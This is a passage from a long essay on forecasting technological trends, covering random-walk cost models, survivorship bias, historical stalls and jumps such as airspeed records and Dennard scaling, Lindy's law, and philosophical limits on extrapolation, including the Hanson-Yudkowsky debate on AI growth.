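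Lafond and colleagues chose that value of θ, however, to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they estimated θ from the cost records, the average was about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. They say they use the correction partly to represent correlation in the data and partly to enlarge the theoretical errors to fit. It is best understood as a safety margin based on past forecasting errors. Some of those errors came from trends that changed pace, which the model does not otherwise allow for.

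The logarithm of solar module costs had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over 33 years, with a K of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond therefore expected it to fall by 1.7 from 2013 to 2030, which would cut costs by a factor of 5.5. The full formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 over those 17 years, so a 2030 price as high as the 2013 price would be 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast. They put the chance of such a price at about 5 percent, without using any information about silicon, factories or subsidies.

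### Trend models and expert judgement

The usual alternative is to ask experts. According to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), reviews of past forecasts have found that experts are often inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their stated ranges. Farmer and Lafond give the example of nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Vested interests and copying other experts may both contribute to such errors.

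Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and cost records. They generated forecasts from various past years using models based on Wright's and Moore's laws, then compared both sets of forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to those costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to contain them. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

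But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and social and market forces. If so, the errors were not independent. A policy that makes the costs of wind and solar power fall faster than expected produces two errors from one cause, so six such technologies provide much less evidence than six independent ones would. One of the researchers similarly warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies.

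Trend forecasts can also overestimate progress. In Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

The comparison is also a limited test of whether understanding a mechanism helps, because the experts had to estimate costs, which depend on wages, interest rates and politics as well as engineering. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project must be customised, which is closer to what they know. The method then uses historical data on similar technologies to estimate how fast costs fall. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs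 by 83 to 100 percent. The experts who rated these three already knew how they had turned out, which could have influenced their ratings. Still, the method can forecast a technology that has almost no cost record of its own, where the random-walk formula is of little use.

### From costs to the spread of technologies

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on these models at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. Besides cost forecasting, it covers patent networks and diffusion curves, which describe how a technology spreads. Diffusion curves give hazard forecasts another possible anchor besides cost, because the harm a technology does can also depend on how many people use it.

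Diffusion has to level off eventually, so a random walk with constant drift is the wrong model for it over long periods. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses S-curves instead and tests their accuracy in a similar way. Its median forecast is that solar power will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy people consume today. The 90 percent range runs from 18 to 290, a factor of 16. For wind it runs from 4 to 17. A validated method can give a very wide range and still be informative. Wagenvoort and colleagues conclude, for example, that even the most aggressive standard energy scenarios are too pessimistic about solar.

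A good fit does not show what causes the growth. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, treats S-curves as regularities in the data and warns that careless use can make a politically contested process look inevitable. The same caution will apply as forecasters extend these methods to AI. INET Oxford plans to study how quickly AI tools spread and improve, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* already compares candidate curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them.

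### Which technologies get into the data

Nagy and colleagues included a technology if they could find at least ten uninterrupted years of cost and production figures in a consistent unit. A product that fails after four years has no such record, and neither does an invention that never leaves the laboratory. The database is therefore biased towards technologies that succeeded at least well enough for somebody to keep making and measuring them.

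Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, maize and nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made this selection using each technology's complete record, so the hindcasts relied on knowledge that a forecaster at the time would not have had. In the early years of nuclear power, for example, nobody could know that its costs would rise.

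The remaining sample is also lopsided. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of the chemical data ends in 1972 because it comes from a book published that year. They repeatedly removed a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in much the same way each time. This is good evidence that no small group in the sample produced the result, but the test cannot correct for technologies that were never included.

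This bias matters most when a technology is new. A total that has grown for decades resembles the technologies in the database, so the historical errors are a reasonable guide to its near future. A technique with three years of promising results might just as easily resemble the failed technologies missing from the database, in which case the formula would overstate its likely progress and understate the uncertainty.

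### From costs to dangers

Nearly all the records in these studies are costs. Cost is convenient because researchers can compare it across very different products, but the product being priced can change over time. A modern transistor differs greatly from an early one, and television sets improved so much that their price alone understates the progress.

Hindcasting of costs measures the error in only the first of the four steps in a hazard forecast, the continuation of the trend. Suppose the forecaster is also unsure, by a factor of ten either way, how much of the resource it takes to cause serious harm. If that uncertainty is independent of the error in the trend, the variances add. For the five-year example with independent shocks, the combined error is a factor of about 12 with 7 years of history and 11 with 40. The extra 33 years of data make almost no difference because nearly all the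 uncertainty is about how much of the resource it takes to cause serious harm.

### When the process changes

The formula assumes that drift, noise and correlation will stay the same as in the period used to estimate them. Farmer and Lafond's test with longer histories supports this assumption over a decade or two. There is evidence against it over longer periods. Information technologies have improved faster than exponentially, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

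A change of technique can invalidate the assumption much sooner. In the toy model of successive techniques, a forecaster who used five years of data from a flat stretch would estimate zero drift and zero noise, and the formula would then predict no change with complete certainty. Real records are rarely that extreme, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign of unusually large shocks in their cost data. But where performance moves in steps, as in the markets that Sood and colleagues studied, a few flat years would make the future look far more predictable than it is.

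The forecaster must also decide how much of the old technique's experience carries over to the new one. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, forecasts differed materially, even with the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one type of equipment, or in one region, was assumed to reduce costs for the others. The random-walk formula has no term for this choice or for the chance that the trend ends. Some forecasters estimate that chance separately with a rule of thumb such as Lindy's law, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends as the default when nothing else is known.

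## How long-running trends have stalled, bent or jumped

The random-walk formula assumes that a trend's underlying growth rate stays the same. That assumption fails when a trend stalls (growth stops or almost stops), bends (growth continues at a clearly different rate) or jumps (a single step brings at least ten years' worth of progress at the old rate). Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, announcing limits to trends that then continued for decades.

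### A stall: the airspeed record

The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was 26 mph. A piston-engined Messerschmitt raised it to 469 mph in 1939, and jets took over after the Second World War. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year over the next decade. A Lockheed YF-12A reached 2,070 mph in 1965. The closely related SR-71 Blackbird set the next record 11 years later, at 2,193 mph, and that record still stands. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year after 1965, it would have reached about 9,900 mph by 2026.

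In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives two reasons for the stall. The last type of engine had reached its limit at around 2,200 mph, and nobody had enough incentive to develop a better one. There is more evidence for the second reason. The SR-71's pilot recalled in Air & Space's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* that the plane normally flew at 3.2 times the speed of sound, so its record of 3.3 times was only slightly faster than usual. A rocket plane, the X-15, had already reached 4,519 mph in 1967. In 2004 NASA flew the uncrewed X-43A at 9.6 times the speed of sound, using an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. That programme cost $230 million over eight years, according to the defence site 19FortyFive, and NASA then cancelled it in favour of another uncrewed craft.

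Faster aircraft existed, but few customers needed them. Satellites, and later drones, took over the SR-71's work of photographing other countries. The SR-71 could fly only about once a week, and accidents destroyed 12 of the 32 that Lockheed built. Airlines had even less reason to pay for speed. Supersonic flight uses five to seven times as much fuel as slower flight, and passengers and cargo made up only about 6 percent of Concorde's weight, compared with 20 percent for a Boeing 747. People on the ground also objected to the noise, and one supersonic bomber flight between New York and Los Angeles led to more than 10,000 complaints. Airliners today fly at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958.

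In 1965, the speed record was rising eight times as fast as it had been a decade earlier. A forecaster who looked only at the graph would not have known how few buyers there were for the next increase in speed.

### A bend: the end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

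P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers divide all its dimensions and the voltage by k. The capacitance also falls by a factor of k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power becomes

(C/k) · (V/k)² · (k · f) = P/k²

Because k² times as many of these transistors fit in the same area, the power used per square millimetre stays the same. In a typical chip generation k was about 1.4, so a chip could have twice as many transistors, each running 40 percent faster, and give off no more heat.

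This depended on lowering the supply voltage with each generation. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and designers had to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor switching fast enough. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold, because the thermal energy of the electrons does not fall when the transistor shrinks. By the mid-2000s, leakage had almost stopped supply voltages from falling any further, at around one volt. If V stays fixed while everything else scales as before, each transistor uses as much power as the larger one did, and the power per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

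The clock speed of Intel's fastest processors rose 30-fold in a decade, from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 1 gigahertz in 2000, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Manufacturers then held clock speeds down. If speeds had kept doubling every two years, processors would have reached about 3,900 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop models peaked at little more than 6 gigahertz.

Transistor counts kept rising. That Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors and NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion, a doubling about every two years. The comparison is rough, because Rubin is a different kind of processor and uses two pieces of silicon. Designers used many of the extra transistors for processor cores that work in parallel. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trends would have predicted transistor counts well but greatly overestimated how fast a computer could do a calculation whose steps must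 follow one another.

Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that the leakage behaviour would not scale with the rest of the transistor. They identified what would end the scaling about thirty years before it happened, but did not give a date.

### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size in years. For example, if a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year gains 200 units in 5 years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough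 that the new value plainly lies outside it.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities equivalent to at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one of any size, and 15 had a large one. But many occurred in noisy or patchy records, where a departure from the best-guess curve is weak evidence of a real jump. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, seven of which are listed in the table.

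| Event | Measure | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
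| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The others were the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear explosives.

The size of some of these discontinuities depends heavily on which curve AI Impacts extended. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that accelerating trend instead reduces the discontinuity to between 11 and 13 years.

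Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that fewer of them count as discontinuities in fast-growing trends. For a quantity that doubles every two years, a large discontinuity, of 100 years, would be a sudden 2^50-fold increase, or about a million billion times. Even a ten-year discontinuity would be a 32-fold increase. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in the energy of particle accelerators, but that energy grew by about 47 percent a year, so a sudden 40-fold increase would not have counted. A much smaller jump could surprise a forecaster worried about a fast-growing resource reaching a dangerous level.

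Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that the trends studied averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The yearly rate is harder to interpret because some records include centuries with little data, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800. A trend in a modern industry could therefore have a higher rate.

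Jumps were also much more common in trends that track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities in these trends and 0.7 in the rest. A single rich or ambitious backer can build an unusually large ship even when it makes little commercial sense, as happened with the *Great Eastern*. Farmer and Lafond may have seen few unusually large shocks in their data because one extravagant project does not change an industry's costs much.

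Some jumps in a record resulted from steady progress that the record did not include. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could fly at about 30 mph, roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft speed and range improved over the next 16 years, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles produced a similar jump, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted this jump, even though there was no sign of it in the record for ocean crossings.

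A trend's growth rate can also change when the trend jumps. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster growth afterwards as well as a higher starting point.

### Limits announced too early

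In optical lithography, or photolithography, experts repeatedly calculated a limit from the physics and were repeatedly wrong. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

resolution = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens), and k₁ depends on the lens, the light-sensitive coating and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s engineers took k₁ to be about 1. A larger lens prints finer lines, but it also reduces the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

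depth of focus = 0.5 · λ / NA²

Chipmakers then needed a depth of focus three times the resolution. Depth of focus was 0.5 · λ / NA² and resolution was λ / NA, so the NA had to be 0.167, whatever the wavelength. Experts thought light with a wavelength much below 0.24 micrometres would be hard to use, so the finest possible lines would be 0.24/0.167, or about 1.4 micrometres wide. They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

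The equations were correct, but the values engineers put into them changed. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which raised the allowable NA to 0.5. Nikon and Canon introduced lens designs that made such large apertures possible. Better coatings and process control reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in more controlled conditions. With NA and k₁ both at 0.5, the same wavelength gives lines of 0.24 micrometres.

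Henderson concludes that experts on optical lithography had mistaken the current performance of lenses, coatings and factories for absolute limits. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, a proposed replacement. In 1994 experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 micrometres and predicted its replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again, as engineers later printed 0.07-micrometre features using light with a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres, according to Semiconductor Digest.

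Physicists made a similar mistake about superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. They thought a successful theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found another that worked above 90 kelvin.

Official forecasters with no such physical theory have also underestimated how long trends would continue. In a series of projections that Alexander reproduces, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The agency presents its scenarios as consequences of stated policy assumptions, but many readers treated them as simple predictions. The United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in national birth rates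 would slow, but the rates kept falling. Alexander thinks the decline may have ended in South Korea, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. He also cites a forecast from early 2026 that growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete would soon level off, which the next model's results contradicted.

Demographers have long set limits to life expectancy that proved too low. In 1928 Louis Dublin put the maximum below 65 years, although New Zealanders were already living longer than that on average. Life expectancy passed such limits an average of five years after they were published, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. Some experts argued for a limit on biological grounds. The gerontologist Leonard Hayflick, quoted in *Demographic Analysis of Aging and Longevity*, held that old age was the only cause of death among old people and that nothing could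 be done about it.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, looked at the highest national life expectancy in each year. This record had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, or some 40 years in total, even as different countries took the lead. They argue that the apparent levelling off in particular countries is misleading, because it reflects laggards catching up and leaders falling behind.

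More recent work points to a slowdown. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Aging*, examined eight of the longest-lived countries plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. José Andrade and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries would live. They estimated that gains from one birth year to the next would be 37 to 52 percent smaller than for people born earlier in the century. More than half of the slowdown arose because deaths before the age of five had already become so rare that few were left to prevent.

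These studies measure different things from Oeppen and Vaupel's record, and neither found a fixed ceiling. But if growth has been slowing since 1990, the slowdown had already begun when Oeppen and Vaupel published. Forecasters can miss a bend in a trend for years because it looks like ordinary variation at first.

### The "as long again" rule

Under Lindy's law, a trend that nobody can explain has an even chance of lasting at least as long as it already has. The formula follows from the single assumption that the observer is equally likely to be looking at any point in the trend's life.

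Let *a* be the trend's age and u the fraction of its life that has passed, so that its total life is a/u. The trend ends within the next t years if a/u is less than a + t, which means that u is greater than a/(a + t). Since u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability is

P(ends within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. One geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, so the formula gives it about a one in 900 million chance of erupting in the next hour. The other last erupted ten minutes ago, so its chance is 60/70, or 86 percent.

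Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, the year commonly given as the start of the era of scaling up models. If a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting another t years, this one, now seven years old, has a 22 percent chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years and a 50 percent chance of ending within seven. Seven years is therefore the median remaining lifetime. Alexander also calls it the average, but this distribution has no finite average because the chance of survival falls too slowly as t increases.

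The result depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Starting from 2017, a date that Alexander also mentions, lowers the two-year risk from 22 to 18 percent. Someone who believes the trend changed pace two years ago, and counts from then, would get 50 percent. In 1965 the trend in the airspeed record was 59 years old, so the rule gave it a 1.7 percent chance of stalling within a year. Counting from the acceleration of 1956 would have given 10 percent.

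The rule also assumes that the observer knows nothing about how long such things usually last. It would give a seven-year-old an even chance of dying before age 14, which is absurd because we know how long people live. Information about costs, customers or physical limits should likewise change the estimate for a trend in technology.

Setting t/(a + t) to one quarter gives t = a/3, which is how Alexander reached his one in four chance of a major new AI technique within three to five years. But *New Paradigms Won't Save You* also lists smaller landmarks, such as the methods introduced in 2024 that let models reason at length before answering. For another advance of that size, the same rule gives a one in four chance within eight months. The forecast therefore depends on how large an advance AI needs, which the rule cannot determine.

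The assumption about when the observer looks is also doubtful here. People tend to become interested in AI just after a breakthrough, so they are more likely to ask about the next one early in the wait. The rule would then underestimate the time left. This makes it unreliable as an upper bound, although Alexander considers it a useful one because the field is growing so fast. When the question is how long a trend will last, the rule may instead overestimate the time left, because people may start asking only when growth seems to be faltering, late in the trend.

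### Trend followers against predictors of limits

In a 1967 report quoted in *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser complained that engineers were so daunted by their immediate problems that they imagined natural barriers ahead. One of his examples was the speed of aircraft, but the airspeed record was already near its peak. In a 1961 article, the writer G. Harry Stine extended a graph of vehicle speeds and concluded that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. According to *PREDICTION*, a mailing-list post about his article, he also used the rise in life expectancy to predict that people born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents.

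Trend followers do better in most of the cases about supposed limits, but this is partly because of how often each side makes a forecast. Suppose a trend lasts 40 years, and each year one person predicts that it will continue for at least five more while another predicts that it will end within five. The first person is right about 35 times and the second about five times, even if neither understands the trend. The first person's mistakes all come in the last five years, when a correct warning would be most useful.

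Some predictions of limits were right. Dennard and colleagues identified the leakage problem, and Moore's 1975 analysis of the causes of growth gave him the correct new doubling time. The US defence secretary Robert McNamara opposed an American supersonic airliner in the 1960s because he was convinced it would never make a profit. The United States abandoned the project, and Concorde, which Britain and France built, was a commercial failure. In the lithography case, experts had the right equation but were wrong about how far lenses, coatings and factory methods could improve. A calculated limit is therefore most useful when it is stated with the assumptions that would have to change for somebody to get past it.

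These cases don't show how often either approach works. Alexander chose his examples to show forecasters calling limits too soon, while Henderson studied lithography because it had survived so many predictions of its end. Correct predictions of limits attract less attention, and some go unrecorded because engineers drop the project. AI Impacts was more systematic, but it chose trends for their likely jumps and did not look for stalls. A fair comparison would choose trends before anyone knew how they turned out and count every published forecast about them. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts come closer to this for costs over periods of up to 20 years, but they did not test predictions based on physical limits.

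## What entitles anyone to extrapolate a trend

Forecasters who extrapolated trends past supposed limits have usually been right, but their record does not show how far to trust the next trend, because relying on that record is itself an extrapolation. Philosophers and economists have long tried to justify inferring the future from the past. They agree that past data alone are not enough, but disagree about what a forecaster has to add.

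### Laws, trends and conditions

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He distinguished laws, which hold everywhere and rule something out, from trends, which are facts about one place and period. Population growth that has lasted thousands of years could change within a decade without breaking any law.

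Popper accepted that trends can be explained. If a forecaster can list conditions sufficient to sustain a trend, it will continue for as long as they hold, and the forecaster can ask how long that will be. Clock speeds, for example, rose quickly while engineers could keep lowering the supply voltage. Popper's complaint was that people treated trends as unconditional because they could not imagine the conditions changing.

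He also argued that nobody can predict scientifically what scientists will discover, so nobody can predict a history that depends on their discoveries. This argument is less damaging to aggregate trends than it seems, because someone who extends a transistor count only has to expect that some invention will sustain the trend, without saying which. But it counts against predicting the properties of the next technique, since those depend on which invention comes next.

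### Many curves fit the same data

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that past observations support conflicting predictions equally well. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, say 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue.

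It is easy to build the same puzzle with a growth curve. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and a forecaster has five yearly observations, from year 0 to year 4. If y is the number of doublings since the start, the data fit y = t exactly. They also exactly fit

y = t + c · t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero in each of the five years. By year 14 the straight line gives 14 doublings. If c is 0.0001, the curve gives 38. If c is −0.0001, the quantity has fallen to about a thousandth of its original value.

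Which forecast looks simplest depends on the scale of the graph, because most people would choose a straight line for its simplicity. On an ordinary scale, a straight line through the airspeed record of 1955 to 1965 reaches about 9,900 mph by 2026. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line multiplies the record by about 2.65 every decade, as happened in that one, and reaches about 800,000 mph by 2026, more than 30 times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

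Goodman answered that people are entitled to use "green" because they have successfully predicted with it many times and never with "grue". He called this entrenchment. Exponential curves have a similar record for technology costs, because Farmer and Lafond measured how well such projections would have done in thousands of past cases. Nobody has a comparable record of projecting how deceptive AI systems will be, or how capable they must be to cause a disaster.

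### Knowing that two cases are alike

Even a well-tested method works only if the new case resembles the old ones. To apply a result from rats to humans, researchers need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if they already knew how the cause works in humans, they would not need the rat study. The philosopher Daniel Steel (2008) calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*.

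Steel's solution is to compare the two only at the stages of the process where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The animals differ mainly in how well their livers neutralise a harmful product of the poison, and at that stage human livers are closer to those of rats. Researchers could therefore tell that rats were the better guide without first establishing the poison's effect on people.

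A trend forecaster has a harder task, because the technique to be compared with past ones does not exist yet, though sometimes a prototype does. For the charge-coupled memory in Moore's 1975 forecast, a laboratory test under background radiation would have been more informative than any number of extra points on his curve. Steel's method cannot be applied to a technique that has no prototype.

### When people respond to the forecast

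Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained how a regularity can fail because somebody relies on it. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A government might therefore try to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship would disappear. Lucas accepted that models built on past behaviour could forecast well in the short run, but argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a new policy.

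Hazard forecasts are especially likely to alter the trends they extrapolate, since people make them in order to change behaviour. If a forecast based on training compute persuades governments to restrict training, growth in compute may slow. A forecast can also help sustain a trend, as Moore's law did when chipmakers used it as a target.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson extrapolates over a much longer period than most forecasters. He divides history into periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their blog posts, includes his list of transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million, farming 10,000 and industry 200. In 2008 he thought another transition was perhaps overdue. He expected it to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double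 every week to month.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson estimated that growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so another speed-up in that range would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

But two speed-ups are very little data. If they are random draws from a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a normal curve), the standard 80 percent range for the next one runs from about 3-fold to 5,500-fold, or a doubling time of anything from five and a half years to one day. When Yudkowsky asked, Hanson himself put the chance that the series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

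### Armstrong's test

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the test in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), partly to judge such patterns without arguing over whether farming and industry are the same kind of event. Half of the test is to imagine different past data with the same outcome, and the other half is to imagine a different outcome with the same data.

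His example is someone who claims that Western dominance was bound to come four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. This claim fails both halves of the test. An asteroid landing in the English Channel would have changed the outcome without changing the date of the theses, and a similar reformer could have appeared in 1217, been burnt and forgotten, and left the rest of history much as it was.

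Armstrong applies the same test to Hanson, who expected the next transition to come from AI or from copying human brains into computers. Besides moving the start of farming, Armstrong imagines industry beginning in ancient Greece, or computing in the nineteenth century if Charles Babbage had finished his machines. These changes would alter Hanson's predicted date for the next transition, but they would not obviously make a brain easier or harder to copy. The arrival of brain copying could also change while the earlier dates Hanson used stayed the same. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, Armstrong suggests, their brains might be so easy to preserve and slice up that people could have copied them by the 1960s or 1970s.

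Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" combines the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing power into one accelerating curve. The law fails for similar reasons, because asteroids and shifting continents could have changed the pace of evolution, and a supervolcanic eruption could have killed all the early humans.

Armstrong could not find a change that would clearly have broken Moore's law. He imagined silicon being scarce, Intel going bankrupt early and photolithography never being discovered, but in each case the industry might have found another way. The trend had already continued through several changes in technique and in what people used computers for.

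Some readers rejected Armstrong's alternative histories. One argued that the Greeks lacked the conditions that made steam engines worth building, such as cheap coal and joint-stock companies. Even if they had industrialised, the gap between farming and industry would have been about 10,000 years instead of 12,000, which might move Hanson's forecast by a decade. Another claimed that farming arose independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering. If so, its date was less of an accident than Armstrong supposed. But others attributed the timing to the end of the last ice age, which is the kind of climatic accident he had in mind.

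Another commenter thought the test only counted data points. The Luther theory has one, Hanson's has four and Moore's law has about 25, and anything with 25 successes would look robust. A reply pointed out that Hanson's and Kurzweil's models also include the data behind Moore's law, so they have at least as many points. This reply works better for Kurzweil than for Hanson. Hanson's data points are whole eras of growth or the transitions between them, so 25 more observations from the industrial era give him no more transitions.

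A more serious weakness is that a trend can pass the test because the person applying it knows too little about the trend's causes. Armstrong says that some trivial change might knock Moore's law off course, "but we just don't know what". In 2000, someone who had never heard of leakage current would have passed the trend in clock speeds, which ended four years later. A chip engineer could have imagined slightly leakier transistors, which would have left the record up to 2000 unchanged but ended the growth sooner.

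Bloom and colleagues' findings make Moore's law look less secure, because if research stopped growing, future progress would slow but the past record would stay the same. Armstrong would probably consider this a success for the test, since he wanted it to expose hidden assumptions. The test is better at exposing assumptions than at separating sound models from unsound ones.

### Moore's law after human-level AI

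Kurzweil extended his graphs of computing power well past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky objected that Moore's law depends on human engineers and how fast they think. If machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering, the process that produced the trend has changed. He argued that Kurzweil extended the trend without addressing that change.

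Yudkowsky had no quarrel with someone who looked at steady growth up to 2008 and drew the line on to 2015. He distinguished three situations:

- If the parts of a problem are precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, people can calculate a result that nobody has seen before.
- If the case belongs to a group with similar causes, such as a building project that may overrun, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan.
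- If the underlying causes change, both methods fail. The best available approach is to think through the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

He called this last approach the "weak inside view". Applying it to Moore's law, he concluded that progress should speed up after superhuman AI, but not by how much or whether it would still be exponential. Computing power might even rise rapidly to its physical limits and stop there. Yudkowsky later made a related objection to using computing power to predict when AI will arrive, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

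He found it hard to think of a historical case where the two approaches had clashed. The record for crossing the Atlantic is one, because only someone who looked at the progress of aircraft as well as ships could have predicted the jump. This supports Yudkowsky, although the useful information came from another trend, in the speed and range of aircraft.

The LessWrong essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule permits Hanson's extrapolation. Past economic transitions took far longer than an explosion, but nobody would use them to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity. The essay argues that people recognise this only because they have already thought about what a bomb does, and that they then bring in a trend if it fits their answer. This is another form of Steel's circle, because the forecaster needs some causal knowledge to decide which past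 cases are relevant.

A comment that appears to be from Hanson replies that the essay only appeals to uncertainty and offers no other way to estimate the rate of change. This objection has some merit, because Yudkowsky's method gives a direction but no date. Anyone who needs a date must still estimate the rate, but needing an estimate is not evidence that the old trend will give the right one.

### Incomplete explanations

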